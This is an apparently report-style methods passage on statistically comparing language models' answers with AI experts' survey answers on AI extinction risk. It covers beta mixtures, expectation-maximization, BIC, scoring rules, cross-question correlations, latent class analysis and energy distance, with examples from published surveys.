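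Answers of exactly 0% need separate treatment because a Beta curve's density at 0 is either zero or infinite unless a is exactly 1, and both values make the calculation fail. The common fix is to replace the zeros with a small number, but Schröder and Rahmann (2017) show in *A hybrid parameter estimation algorithm for beta mixtures* that the fitted a and b can depend strongly on which number is chosen. They fitted a single Beta curve to ten zeros and ten values from 0.01 to 0.10 using maximum likelihood, the standard method, which looks for the curve that makes the data most probable.

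Their own method assigns all the zeros to the group with the smallest a. For AI risk, it seems better to give the zeros a share of their own, since it is unclear what those experts meant. That share is just the fraction of experts who answered 0%. Any answers of exactly 100% need the same treatment. The algorithm then works on the remaining answers:

1. Choose starting values. *MHCVision*, a tool that estimates error rates for predictions in immunology, sorts the data, splits them in half and uses each half's mean and variance.
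2. For each expert, calculate the probability of belonging to the low camp, as in the table above. This is the expectation step.
3. Set the low camp's share to the average of these probabilities.
4. Re-estimate each camp's shape, counting each expert in proportion to their probability of belonging to it. Someone who answers 20% on the smooth panel counts as 0.55 of a person in the low camp and 0.45 in the high camp. This is the maximization step.
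5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 4, maximum likelihood has no formula for a and b, as *A novel family of beta mixture models* (2022) notes for a similar model, so a computer has to search for them. Schröder and Rahmann use a shortcut. They calculate the camp's weighted mean m and variance v, and then

s = m(1 − m)/v − 1, a = m × s, b = (1 − m) × s

For the smooth panel's low camp, m is 0.05 and v is 0.00226, so s is 20, which gives back a = 1 and b = 19.

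This example runs one round of expectation-maximization on answers from twelve invented experts. Two answer 0%, so the zero share is 2/12, or 17%. The others answer 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 50 and 60%. Splitting them in half gives a low group with a mean of 3.2% and a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and a high group with a mean of 36% and a standard deviation of 18.5 points. The expectation step then gives each expert who said 5% a probability of 0.94 of belonging to the low group, and the expert who said 10% a probability of 0.10. After re-estimation, the low group's mean is 3.3% and its standard deviation is 1.9 points. Because the low group is now wider, the expert who said 10% will have more weight in it in the next round.

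Different starting values can lead to different final answers, so researchers normally run the algorithm many times and keep the fit with the highest likelihood. The shortcut is fast and works well on awkward data, but Schröder and Rahmann had not shown that it always converges. It also doesn't maximize the likelihood, which matters for the next step, so a sensible compromise is to start with the shortcut and finish with maximum likelihood.

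### How many groups?

Adding a group never makes the best possible fit worse, so a researcher needs a rule for when to stop. The usual one is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

Here L is the likelihood (the densities of all the answers multiplied together), k is the number of estimated parameters and n is the number of answers. The model with the lowest BIC is preferred. One Beta curve has two parameters, while a mixture of two curves has five, two for each curve plus the share. With 100 answers, adding the second curve lowers the BIC only if it raises ln L by more than 1.5 × ln 100, or about 6.9. With 1,321 answers, the threshold is about 10.8.

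On the smooth panel, fitting two groups instead of the best single Beta curve raises ln L by about 0.16 per expert. With 100 experts the gain is about 16, well above the penalty. With 30 experts the gain and the penalty are about equal, so a survey of that size would miss the second group about half the time. This is an easy case because the groups' means are 45 points apart.

Small surveys can't determine the number of groups. It is best to choose the number based on something outside the data, such as an earlier survey, and to show how the results change with one group more or fewer. Even when the number is known, each group's share of the experts is uncertain. With 100 experts, a share of 40% has a standard error of about 5 points if it is obvious which group each expert belongs to, and more if the groups overlap. It would therefore be hard to distinguish a language model that splits 50–50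 from one that splits 60–40.

Large surveys have the opposite problem, because BIC will accept extra groups that only correct for a curve of the wrong shape. For example, the single Beta curve for the 2023 survey underestimates the share of answers at 10% or more by about eight percentage points, probably because respondents rounded. A second group that only corrected this error would raise ln L by about 17, more than the 10.8 that BIC requires. The 17 is approximate, since maximum likelihood would choose a somewhat different single curve, but it shows how easily 1,321 rounded answers could produce a spurious camp.

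Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved a general version of this for Bayesian mixture models, which give a probability to each possible number of groups. If the assumed shape of the groups is even slightly wrong, then under mild conditions the probability of any particular number of groups falls to zero as the data grow, and the estimate keeps rising. Setting a maximum doesn't help much, because with enough data the estimate typically settles at the maximum, so a model that allows at most two groups will tend to find two.

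Latent class analysis is a mixture model for multiple-choice answers. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) applies it to nine questions about AI that 5,255 people answered in a survey of the US public.

| Number of classes | BIC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 114,064 |
| 2 | 103,665 |
| 3 | 100,067 |
| 4 | 98,939 |
| 5 | 98,252 |
| 6 | 97,686 |
| 7 | 97,584 |

The study tested up to seven classes, and BIC was still falling at seven. It settled on four, partly because the improvement slowed after that and partly because the smallest class in the five-class model contained only 1.5% of the sample. These reasons are reasonable, but they are judgments. The method also assumes that a person's answers to different questions are independent within a class, and 26 of the 36 pairs of questions violated this assumption.

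The classes that Rafe and colleagues found cast doubt on their conclusion that Americans fall into distinct profiles rather than along a single continuum. Members of one class typically said they were "somewhat concerned" about each risk, members of another said "very concerned", and a third class was more alarmed still. A mixture model would produce much the same classes if it were fitted to a continuum.

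Researchers can partly correct for skew and rounding. Beta curves can be skewed, so they need fewer spurious groups than bell curves do. To allow for rounding, a researcher can treat an answer of 5% as meaning anything from, say, 3% to 7.5%, and use the probability of that range instead of the density at one point. This also prevents a group from shrinking onto a single popular answer, where its density would grow without limit. The simulation suggested for the dip test works here too, using the improvement in fit instead of the dip.

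A deeper objection is that there may be no true number of camps. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) contrasts data that certainly come from separate sources, such as recordings of several neurons, with cases where asking for the "true" number is meaningless. Opinions about AI seem closer to the latter. That would be a serious problem for a theory of why experts disagree, but it matters less for testing a language model, because two groups can be a useful summary of a panel even if a few experts fit neither.

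### Two ways to score a model wrongly

An obvious way to score a language model is to fit the mixture to the experts' answers and average the log density of the model's answers on the fitted curve. A model that always gives the experts' most common answer gets the best score. The table shows this score for the smooth panel, along with the reverse score, which is the average log density of the experts' answers on the model's curve; higher is better for both.

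| Language model | Model's answers on the experts' curve | Experts' answers on the model's curve |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 5% | 1.51 | −∞ |
| Reproduces only the low camp | 1.52 | −2.99 |
| Reproduces both camps but swaps their shares | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Reproduces the panel exactly | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Always answers 23% | −1.05 | −∞ |

In the first column of scores, a model that always answers 5% gets twice the score of a perfect copy of the panel. A model that always answered 1% would score even higher, at 2.25. The calculation is useful for penalizing answers in the gap between the camps, but it doesn't detect when a model leaves out answers that the panel gave.

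No model can score higher than the panel's own distribution in the second column. Any model that leaves out the 40% of experts in the high camp scores worse, as it does on the Kullback-Leibler divergence that averages over the experts' answers. A model that always gives the same answer scores minus infinity because its density is zero everywhere else. To get finite scores, a researcher can mix every model's distribution with a uniform distribution from 0 to 100%, giving the uniform part a small weight. This weight affects the scores, as the replacement for zeros does, so it should be the same for every model and stated in advance.

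Another advantage of the second column is that nobody has to decide how many camps there are. A researcher who scores the experts' actual answers on the model's curve needs the experts' mixture only to explain the score.

Another method is to calculate the probability that each of the language model's answers belongs to each expert camp, then add up the probabilities. This can miss answers that are unusual for both camps, because the probabilities only compare the camps with each other. On the smooth panel, for example, an answer of 19.5% belongs to the low camp with probability 0.60 and to the high camp with probability 0.40. A model that always gave this answer would appear to match the camps' shares exactly, even though the answer is typical of neither camp.

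It is safer to fit a separate mixture to the language model's answers and compare its shares, centers and widths with the experts'. If the model gives only a few different answers, counting them works better than fitting a curve. For example, if a model answers 19.5% in every run, a count is enough to show one group with no width.

### The shares depend on who answered

A fitted share describes the people in the sample, and it can differ widely between samples. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a Harvard audience's answers to a lightly adapted version of the extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%, compared with a mean of 16.2% for the AI researchers in the 2023 survey.

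If both samples were mixtures of the smooth panel's two camps, about a quarter of the researchers and nearly everyone in the audience would be in the high camp. The real explanation is probably more complicated. The study notes that the audience chose to attend and picked from ranges instead of writing a number, that the wording differed slightly, and that AI advanced a lot in the more than two years between the surveys.

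The shares in a mixture do depend on whom the survey recruited, but so does every metric that compares a model with a whole panel. Recruitment affects a mean or a Wasserstein distance just as much, and the result doesn't show the effect. With a mixture, a researcher can at least separate the shares from the centers and widths, which don't depend on how many people the survey recruited from each camp, as long as those recruits are typical of their camp. The researcher can then easily replace the shares if better estimates for the whole profession become available.

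### Known groups or fitted groups

A researcher can use groups known in advance, such as safety researchers and other academics, instead of looking for hidden groups. This avoids most of the problems above, because the number of groups is fixed, every expert's group is certain, and nobody has to assume a shape for each group's distribution of answers. Known groups also suit tests of personas, since each persona can be compared with a real group.

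The weakness is that people in the same job often disagree. Field's survey included 73 academics, 18 people from industry and 10 safety researchers. The table gives their average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 5, with three of the nine statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
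| Advanced AIs will develop drives to preserve themselves | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The groups differ a lot on the first statement but hardly at all on the third, which is central to the view of AI as an "uncontrollable agent". A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that profession accounts for at most a fifth of the variance in the answers to any of the nine statements. The rest is variation within professions, so a language model could match every profession's average and still miss most of the variation in the answers.

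Rafe and colleagues found something similar among the public. Ten characteristics, including age, education and politics, explained very little about which class a person belonged to. Grouping people by those characteristics instead of by the fitted classes would have hidden most of the differences in opinion.

For a survey on AI risk, it is probably best to group experts by both camp and profession. A mixture model can fit two camps to all the experts together, with the same centers and widths for every profession, but let the share of experts in each camp vary by profession. It might show that 70% of one profession and 20% of another are in the camp with the higher center. A language model answering as a member of each profession should then reproduce both percentages. This method needs a much larger sample than Field's survey, which had only ten safety researchers, so the standard error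 of their share would be about 15 percentage points.

### Mixtures fitted to real experts

No published study appears to have fitted a mixture model to experts' probabilities of an AI catastrophe, although the 2023 survey's data would allow it. Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each respondent's forecasts of when AI will reach certain milestones, but they then average the curves into one. This pools the forecasts without identifying groups of respondents with similar views.

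The closest study, *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022), covers more ordinary risks. Bao surveyed about 2,200 US-based scientists who had published AI-related research, asking them to rate how likely AI was to have various effects. The latent class analysis used eight of these effects, including improving health, strengthening the economy, displacing workers and threatening personal liberties. Bao chose the five-class model because it had the lowest BIC and made theoretical sense.

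| Class | Share | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 41% | High | High |
| Supportive | 23% | High | Low |
| Skeptical | 21% | Low | High |
| Ambiguous | 9% | Medium | Medium |
| Indifferent | 6% | Low to medium | Low to medium |

The supportive and skeptical classes correspond to optimists and pessimists about AI, but together they make up only 44% of the sample of AI scientists. Scientists in the largest class think that both the benefits and the harms are likely. None of the questions was about extinction, so these shares can't be used to estimate how scientists divide on extinction risk. They do suggest that two groups may be too few to describe the answers when a survey asks about more than one topic.

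In *The Economics of p(doom)*, economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. They mention Field's two groups in a footnote, describing one as having a low probability of doom and the other a high one, although Field's nine statements don't measure probability. Their calculations don't yet include the two groups, and use one probability at a time for a single planner who decides on behalf of everyone.

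Their breakdown of that probability is more useful here. It multiplies the chance that AI able to do all valuable work arrives (p₁), the chance that it then takes over (p₂), and the chance that its goals are either wrong from the start (p₃) or go wrong later and can't be corrected (p₄):

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × (p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄)

If all four probabilities are 50%, the result is 19%. If such AI is certain to arrive, the chances of a takeover and of wrong goals are 30% each, and p₄ is 50%, the result is 20%. Growiec and Prettner invented these values as illustrations, but two real experts could easily hold such views. A mixture model fitted to answers to the extinction question would put both experts in the same group, although one is sure that this kind of AI is coming and the other gives it a 50% chance.

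## Matching actual experts across several questions

Suppose half the experts on a panel answer yes to two questions and the other half answer no to both. A model that chooses yes or no with equal probability, independently for each question, also answers yes half the time, so its distance from the experts is 0 on both questions. But half of its answer sheets (each sheet is one respondent's answers to all the questions) match no expert's, because a quarter are yes then no and another quarter are no then yes.

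This problem gets worse with more questions. If half the experts answered yes to all nine questions and the other half answered no to all nine, over 99% of the coin-tossing model's answer sheets would match no expert's. Averaging the distances for the nine questions wouldn't reveal this, because each distance is 0.

Some studies nonetheless draw conclusions about whole outlooks from separate questions. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) compared simulated and real physicists on 30 statements, found that their average agreement differed by 8.4% per statement, and concluded that their philosophical views are very similar. That may be true, but averages for separate statements can't show whether any simulated physicist combines opinions the way a real one does.

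### Opinions that go together

In Field's survey of AI experts, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, and 35% agreed that we can always turn AIs off if they behave badly. The two opinions had a correlation of at least 0.25. The table shows three ways of combining them that keep both percentages the same. The middle row assumes a correlation of exactly 0.25 between agreeing with one statement and agreeing with the other.

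| Link between the opinions | Agree with both | Agree with only one | Agree with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 46% | 41% |
| Correlation of 0.25 | 19% | 35% | 47% |
| As strong as possible | 35% | 2% | 63% |

If the experts resemble the middle row, about a third of them hold one of these opinions without the other. Matching them would require changing 12% of the answer sheets from a model whose answers are unrelated, compared with 33% from a model whose sheets fall into two camps, with both opinions or neither. Exaggerating the camps is therefore the larger error here.

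With more questions, a researcher can compare all the correlations at once. Nine statements, for example, form 36 pairs. The researcher calculates each pair's correlation across the experts and again across the model's answer sheets, then compares the two lists of 36 correlations. Correlating the lists shows whether the same pairs of statements are related in both, and the average difference between the lists shows whether the relationships are equally strong.

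Both figures are necessary. Suppose three pairs have correlations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 among experts and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in a model. The pattern matches perfectly, but the average error is 0.4. A model that answers at random has correlations of about zero, so its average error is only 0.2, even though it doesn't reproduce the experts' pattern.

The experts' own correlations are uncertain too. The p-values that Field published imply about 82 complete responses. At that sample size, the correlation of 0.33 between the "too far away" and "overstated" statements has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.51. If the true correlations were weak, the correlation for each pair of statements would differ by about 0.11 on average between two random samples of 100 experts from the same population. Reducing that difference to 0.05 would take about 500 experts in each sample.

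It also helps to check a survey's published correlations, because its summary can be misleading. Field reports a correlation of 0.33 between believing that some AIs may deserve moral consideration and expecting AIs to develop drives to preserve themselves. This is among the stronger correlations Field reports, yet Field describes the belief about moral consideration as nearly unrelated to the others. A model whose answers linked the two beliefs would match the experts' answers, despite that description.

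### Collecting a model's answer sheets

To produce an answer sheet, a model has to answer all the questions as the same respondent. If a researcher asks each question in a fresh conversation and gives the model no persona, nothing links the answers, so any way of combining them into sheets is arbitrary. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* sampled each question separately and therefore had to correlate the average answers of ten demographic groups instead of individuals' answers. Its results show whether groups that score high on one question also score high on another, but not how one person's opinions are related.

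The opposite mistake is to request many respondents in one reply. In *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, Robinson (2026) had two models answer as 2,000 people from a European survey, generating either one or ten people per reply. Requesting ten raised the average error in the correlations by about half for one model and more than doubled it for the other, mostly because the correlations came out too strong. But it also brought the answer distributions for single questions slightly closer to the human ones, so a researcher who checked only those distributions would have chosen the worse method.

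### What studies have found

*The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) is the study closest to a survey of AI experts, though its experts are philosophers. Shi and Haupt gave seven models the profiles of 277 professional philosophers, including their specialties and where they took their doctorates, and had each model answer 100 philosophical questions as each philosopher. On a typical question, the philosophers' answers had 1.4 to 2.4 times the variance of the models' answers. Shi and Haupt also measured how answers to each pair of questions correlated, first among the philosophers and then among the models' simulated philosophers. These two sets of correlations correlated with each other at only 0.04 to 0.16. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, and GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than the older GPT-4o.

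These scores understate how well the models do, because the philosophers had answered only 19% of the questions. If the gaps were random, only about ten philosophers would have answered both questions in a typical pair, and a correlation based on ten people is mostly noise. Assuming the true correlations are typically about 0.15 in size, a model that reproduced them exactly would score only about 0.4, which is still well above the best model's score.

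A larger survey of 1,785 philosophers provides better evidence that the models stereotype experts. Specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favor an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the models' answers, the average gap was 69 points.

The most recent study uses surveys of the general public but has much more complete data. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, had three models simulate real respondents to three US surveys, given their age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Correlations between opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong among the simulated people as among the real ones. For a second sample of real people, the ratio was between 0.98 and 1.08, so sampling noise can't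 explain the gap.

On the one survey that all three models answered, the ratio was 1.7 for Qwen3.8-27B, 2.8 for Gemma 4 and 4.6 for GPT-6.1 Sol. This isn't enough to conclude that stronger models do worse, because GPT-6.1 Sol gave all of a person's answers in one reply, so each answer could influence the next, while the smaller models answered each question separately. But the ratio was above 1 for all three models, and Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, found a difference in the same direction when they compared 28 models with a US survey on 52 questions.

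A model can match people closely on single questions but poorly on how answers to different questions correlate. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave four small models 143 questions from the World Values Survey and treated each conversation as one respondent. On single questions, one setup of the Mistral model was about as close to Americans as people in other Western countries are. But the distance between its correlations and the Americans' was 1.62, compared with 0.64 to 0.95 between the populations of different countries.

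Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, came close to recreating the coin-toss example with real data. They trained a model on teachers' answers to one question at a time and tested it on 8,000 teachers from countries absent from the training data. The Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.012 for single questions but 0.150 for sets of related answers. They then trained a second model on whole answer sheets, adjusting how often each sheet appeared to keep the single-question distributions the same. The divergence stayed at 0.012 for single questions and fell to 0.013 for sets of answers. This failure can therefore be fixed, at least when thousands of complete answer sheets are available for training. No survey of AI experts on Field's questions is anywhere near that large.

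### The distance to the nearest expert

Correlations describe a whole population, but a researcher can also judge a single answer sheet by finding the expert whose answers are most similar. The distance between two sheets is the number of steps by which their answers differ, added up over all the questions. If one respondent answers two questions with "agree" and "neither" and another answers "strongly agree" and "disagree", their sheets are two steps apart. The nearest-expert distance of a model's sheet is its distance from the closest expert's sheet, and the model's score is the average of these distances over all its sheets.

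In the coin-toss example, half the answer sheets match an expert's exactly and the other half are one step from the nearest expert's, so the score is 0.5. Every expert in that example gave the same answers as another expert, so a score above 0 is a bad sign. But in a real survey, most experts may well match no one else on their panel, because nine five-point questions allow 5⁹ = 1,953,125 different answer sheets, and a survey with about a hundred respondents can contain at most about a hundred of them.

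The score therefore needs a baseline, which is the average distance from each expert to the nearest other expert. In an artificial panel of 100 people who answer all nine questions at random, two people are 14.4 steps apart on average, and the nearest other person is about six steps away. A model whose sheets were six steps from the nearest panel member would match the panel as closely as the panel's members match each other. Real experts' answers are less scattered than this, so their baseline should be lower. The baseline also falls slowly as the panel grows, to about four steps for 1,000 random respondents, so scores from panels of different sizes are not comparable.

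A model can beat the baseline of six steps without representing the experts as a group. If it answers "neither" to all nine questions, its answer sheet is in the middle of the scale, about five steps from the nearest person on the random panel. If it copies one expert's sheet every time, the distance is 0. Measuring the distance from each expert to the model's nearest sheet as well corrects for this. For the model that always answers "neither", that distance averages 10.8 steps, far above the baseline. Using the same number of model sheets as experts keeps this second measure fair, because a model with a million varied sheets would have one close to every expert.

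A hundred experts are enough to calculate a baseline for the whole panel, but too few to calculate one for a small group of like-minded experts within it. An expert with unusual views may have no close neighbor only because the survey reached few people who share those views.

### Finding groups from whole answer sheets

Latent class analysis sorts respondents into groups by their answers to all the questions. As a mixture model, it gives each answer sheet the probability

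P(sheet) = Σₖ πₖ × Πⱼ ρⱼₖ

where πₖ is the share of class k and ρⱼₖ is the probability that one of its members gives the answer on the sheet to question j. Because of the assumption of independence within a class, the classes have to explain all the links between questions. In the coin-toss example, the experts form one class that always says yes and another that always says no. The model's sheets need only one class, which says yes half the time.

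Several answers can identify an expert's camp much better than one can. Suppose there are two equally large camps, and members of the first agree with each of several statements 80% of the time, while members of the second do so 20% of the time. Someone who agrees with one statement has an 80% chance of being in the first camp. Agreeing with two raises this to 94%, and with three to 98%. The correlation between any two statements is still only 0.36, not much higher than the 0.33 in Field's data. Modest correlations are therefore compatible with fairly distinct camps as well as with a continuum of opinion.

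The method needs a lot of data. For nine five-point questions, a model with two classes has 73 numbers to estimate, which is far too many for about 82 answer sheets. Reducing each answer to "agrees" or "doesn't agree" cuts this to 19. A second class then has to raise the log-likelihood by about 0.27 per expert to lower the BIC. Camps as distinct as those in the example would raise it by about 1.1 if all nine statements divided them equally well, so even a small survey could detect them. Detecting less distinct camps, or more than two, would probably take several hundred experts.

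Small classes need particular care. Rafe and colleagues required every class to contain more than 5% of their sample, which would be about five people in Field's survey. *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas* (2026), which used a large sample, set another sensible rule before its analysis. It counted an extra class only if that class showed a new combination of features, not if it merely split an existing class by overall level. In a survey on AI risk, that rule would stop a researcher from reporting "worried" and "very worried" experts as two schools of thought.

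As with a single question, the model's sheets need their own classes, because they may not fit any of the experts' classes. In the coin-toss example, a sheet with a yes followed by a no fits neither of the experts' two classes.

### The energy distance

The energy distance compares two sets of answer sheets without looking for groups. *An Efficient and Distribution-Free Two-Sample Test Based on Energy Statistics* (2017) gives the standard definition:

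energy distance = 2 × E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

Here X and X′ are the sheets of two randomly chosen experts, Y and Y′ are two random sheets from the model, and E means the average. For one question, the formula gives twice the Cramér distance. For several questions, it gives zero only if each combination of answers is as common among the experts as in the model's sheets.

That guarantee holds for the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. It fails if the researcher adds up the steps, as for the nearest-expert distance, because the total then splits into one energy distance per question. In the coin-toss example, with yes scored as 1 and no as 0, each of those is zero. All three averages are 1, so the total is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. With the straight-line distance, the averages are 0.854 between experts and model, 0.707 between experts and 0.854 between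 the model's sheets, which gives an energy distance of 0.146.

The size of the result is hard to interpret. *Multivariate two-sample test statistics based on data depth* (2023) describes a version that divides the result by 2 × E|X − Y|, so that it runs from 0 to 1. The coin-tossing model scores only 0.09 on this version, although half its answer sheets match no expert's. The reshuffling test that Hong and colleagues used on single questions is a better approach, but here it must keep the answers on each sheet together.

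The calculation doesn't require estimating classes or correlations, so it works on small samples, but it may not detect much. With 100 experts and 100 model sheets, chance alone gives an uncorrected energy distance of about 0.014 in the coin-toss example, a tenth of the actual distance of 0.146. The weaker link between the "tools" and "turn them off" statements is much harder to detect. A model whose answers lacked this link would have an energy distance of 0.008 from the experts, while chance alone would give about 0.016. Detecting the missing link reliably from these two questions would take at least several hundred experts, though more questions would help.

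Another option is to train a classifier to tell human answer sheets from a model's. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees on 68 questions about work. Given one human sheet and one from a typical model, a simple classifier picked out the human one about 99% of the time. The models' answers varied less within each sheet, which alone may have been enough to identify many of them, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the models combined opinions strangely. A classifier can use any difference between the sheets, and the researcher still has to find out which one it used.

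### Does a model need to resemble anyone?

When the aim is accuracy, a model need not agree with any expert. A hundred experts hold very few of the possible combinations of opinions, and the correct one may not be among them, so a large nearest-expert distance is not an error in itself. The distance does matter when the aim is to represent experts, because a user who asks what experts think should not get a view that none of them holds.

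Even when the goal is to measure accuracy, an unusual combination of answers may still be coherent. Suppose a model strongly agrees that future AIs will be tools without their own goals and also that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This mixes the two outlooks that Field described, but it makes sense if the danger comes from people who misuse the tools. One of Field's respondents named "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" as the most pressing current risk.

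If a model gives a 5% chance that AI will ever cause human extinction and a 10% chance that it will do so within 100 years, its answers contradict each other, because extinction at any time includes extinction within 100 years. The model might still score very well on a distance metric, since both numbers are close to what many experts say. A model that strongly agrees both that AIs will have no drives of their own and that advanced AIs will develop drives to preserve themselves is nearly as inconsistent, because the two views fit together only for someone who thinks such advanced AIs will never exist.

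Researchers can list such contradictions in advance and count them in both the experts' answers and the model's. A model that contradicts itself less often than the experts do is a less faithful copy of them, but it may be a better adviser. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) argues that output with a cleaner structure than the human data should count as a failure. This rule makes sense when simulating a survey, but not when choosing a forecaster.

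Repeating the questions helps distinguish a settled new view from random answers. In a survey that Bang and colleagues used, people who answered the same questions ten days apart switched sides in 8.1% of cases. The Qwen model's simulated people switched in 15% to 18% of cases when the researchers made them more varied with the usual methods, such as a higher temperature. These methods weakened the exaggerated correlations, but largely by adding noise. A model that gives the same unusual combination of answers each time, even when the wording changes, at least has a consistent position. Whether that position is correct depends on the reasons for it, which experts from both camps can judge even if none of them shares the conclusion.
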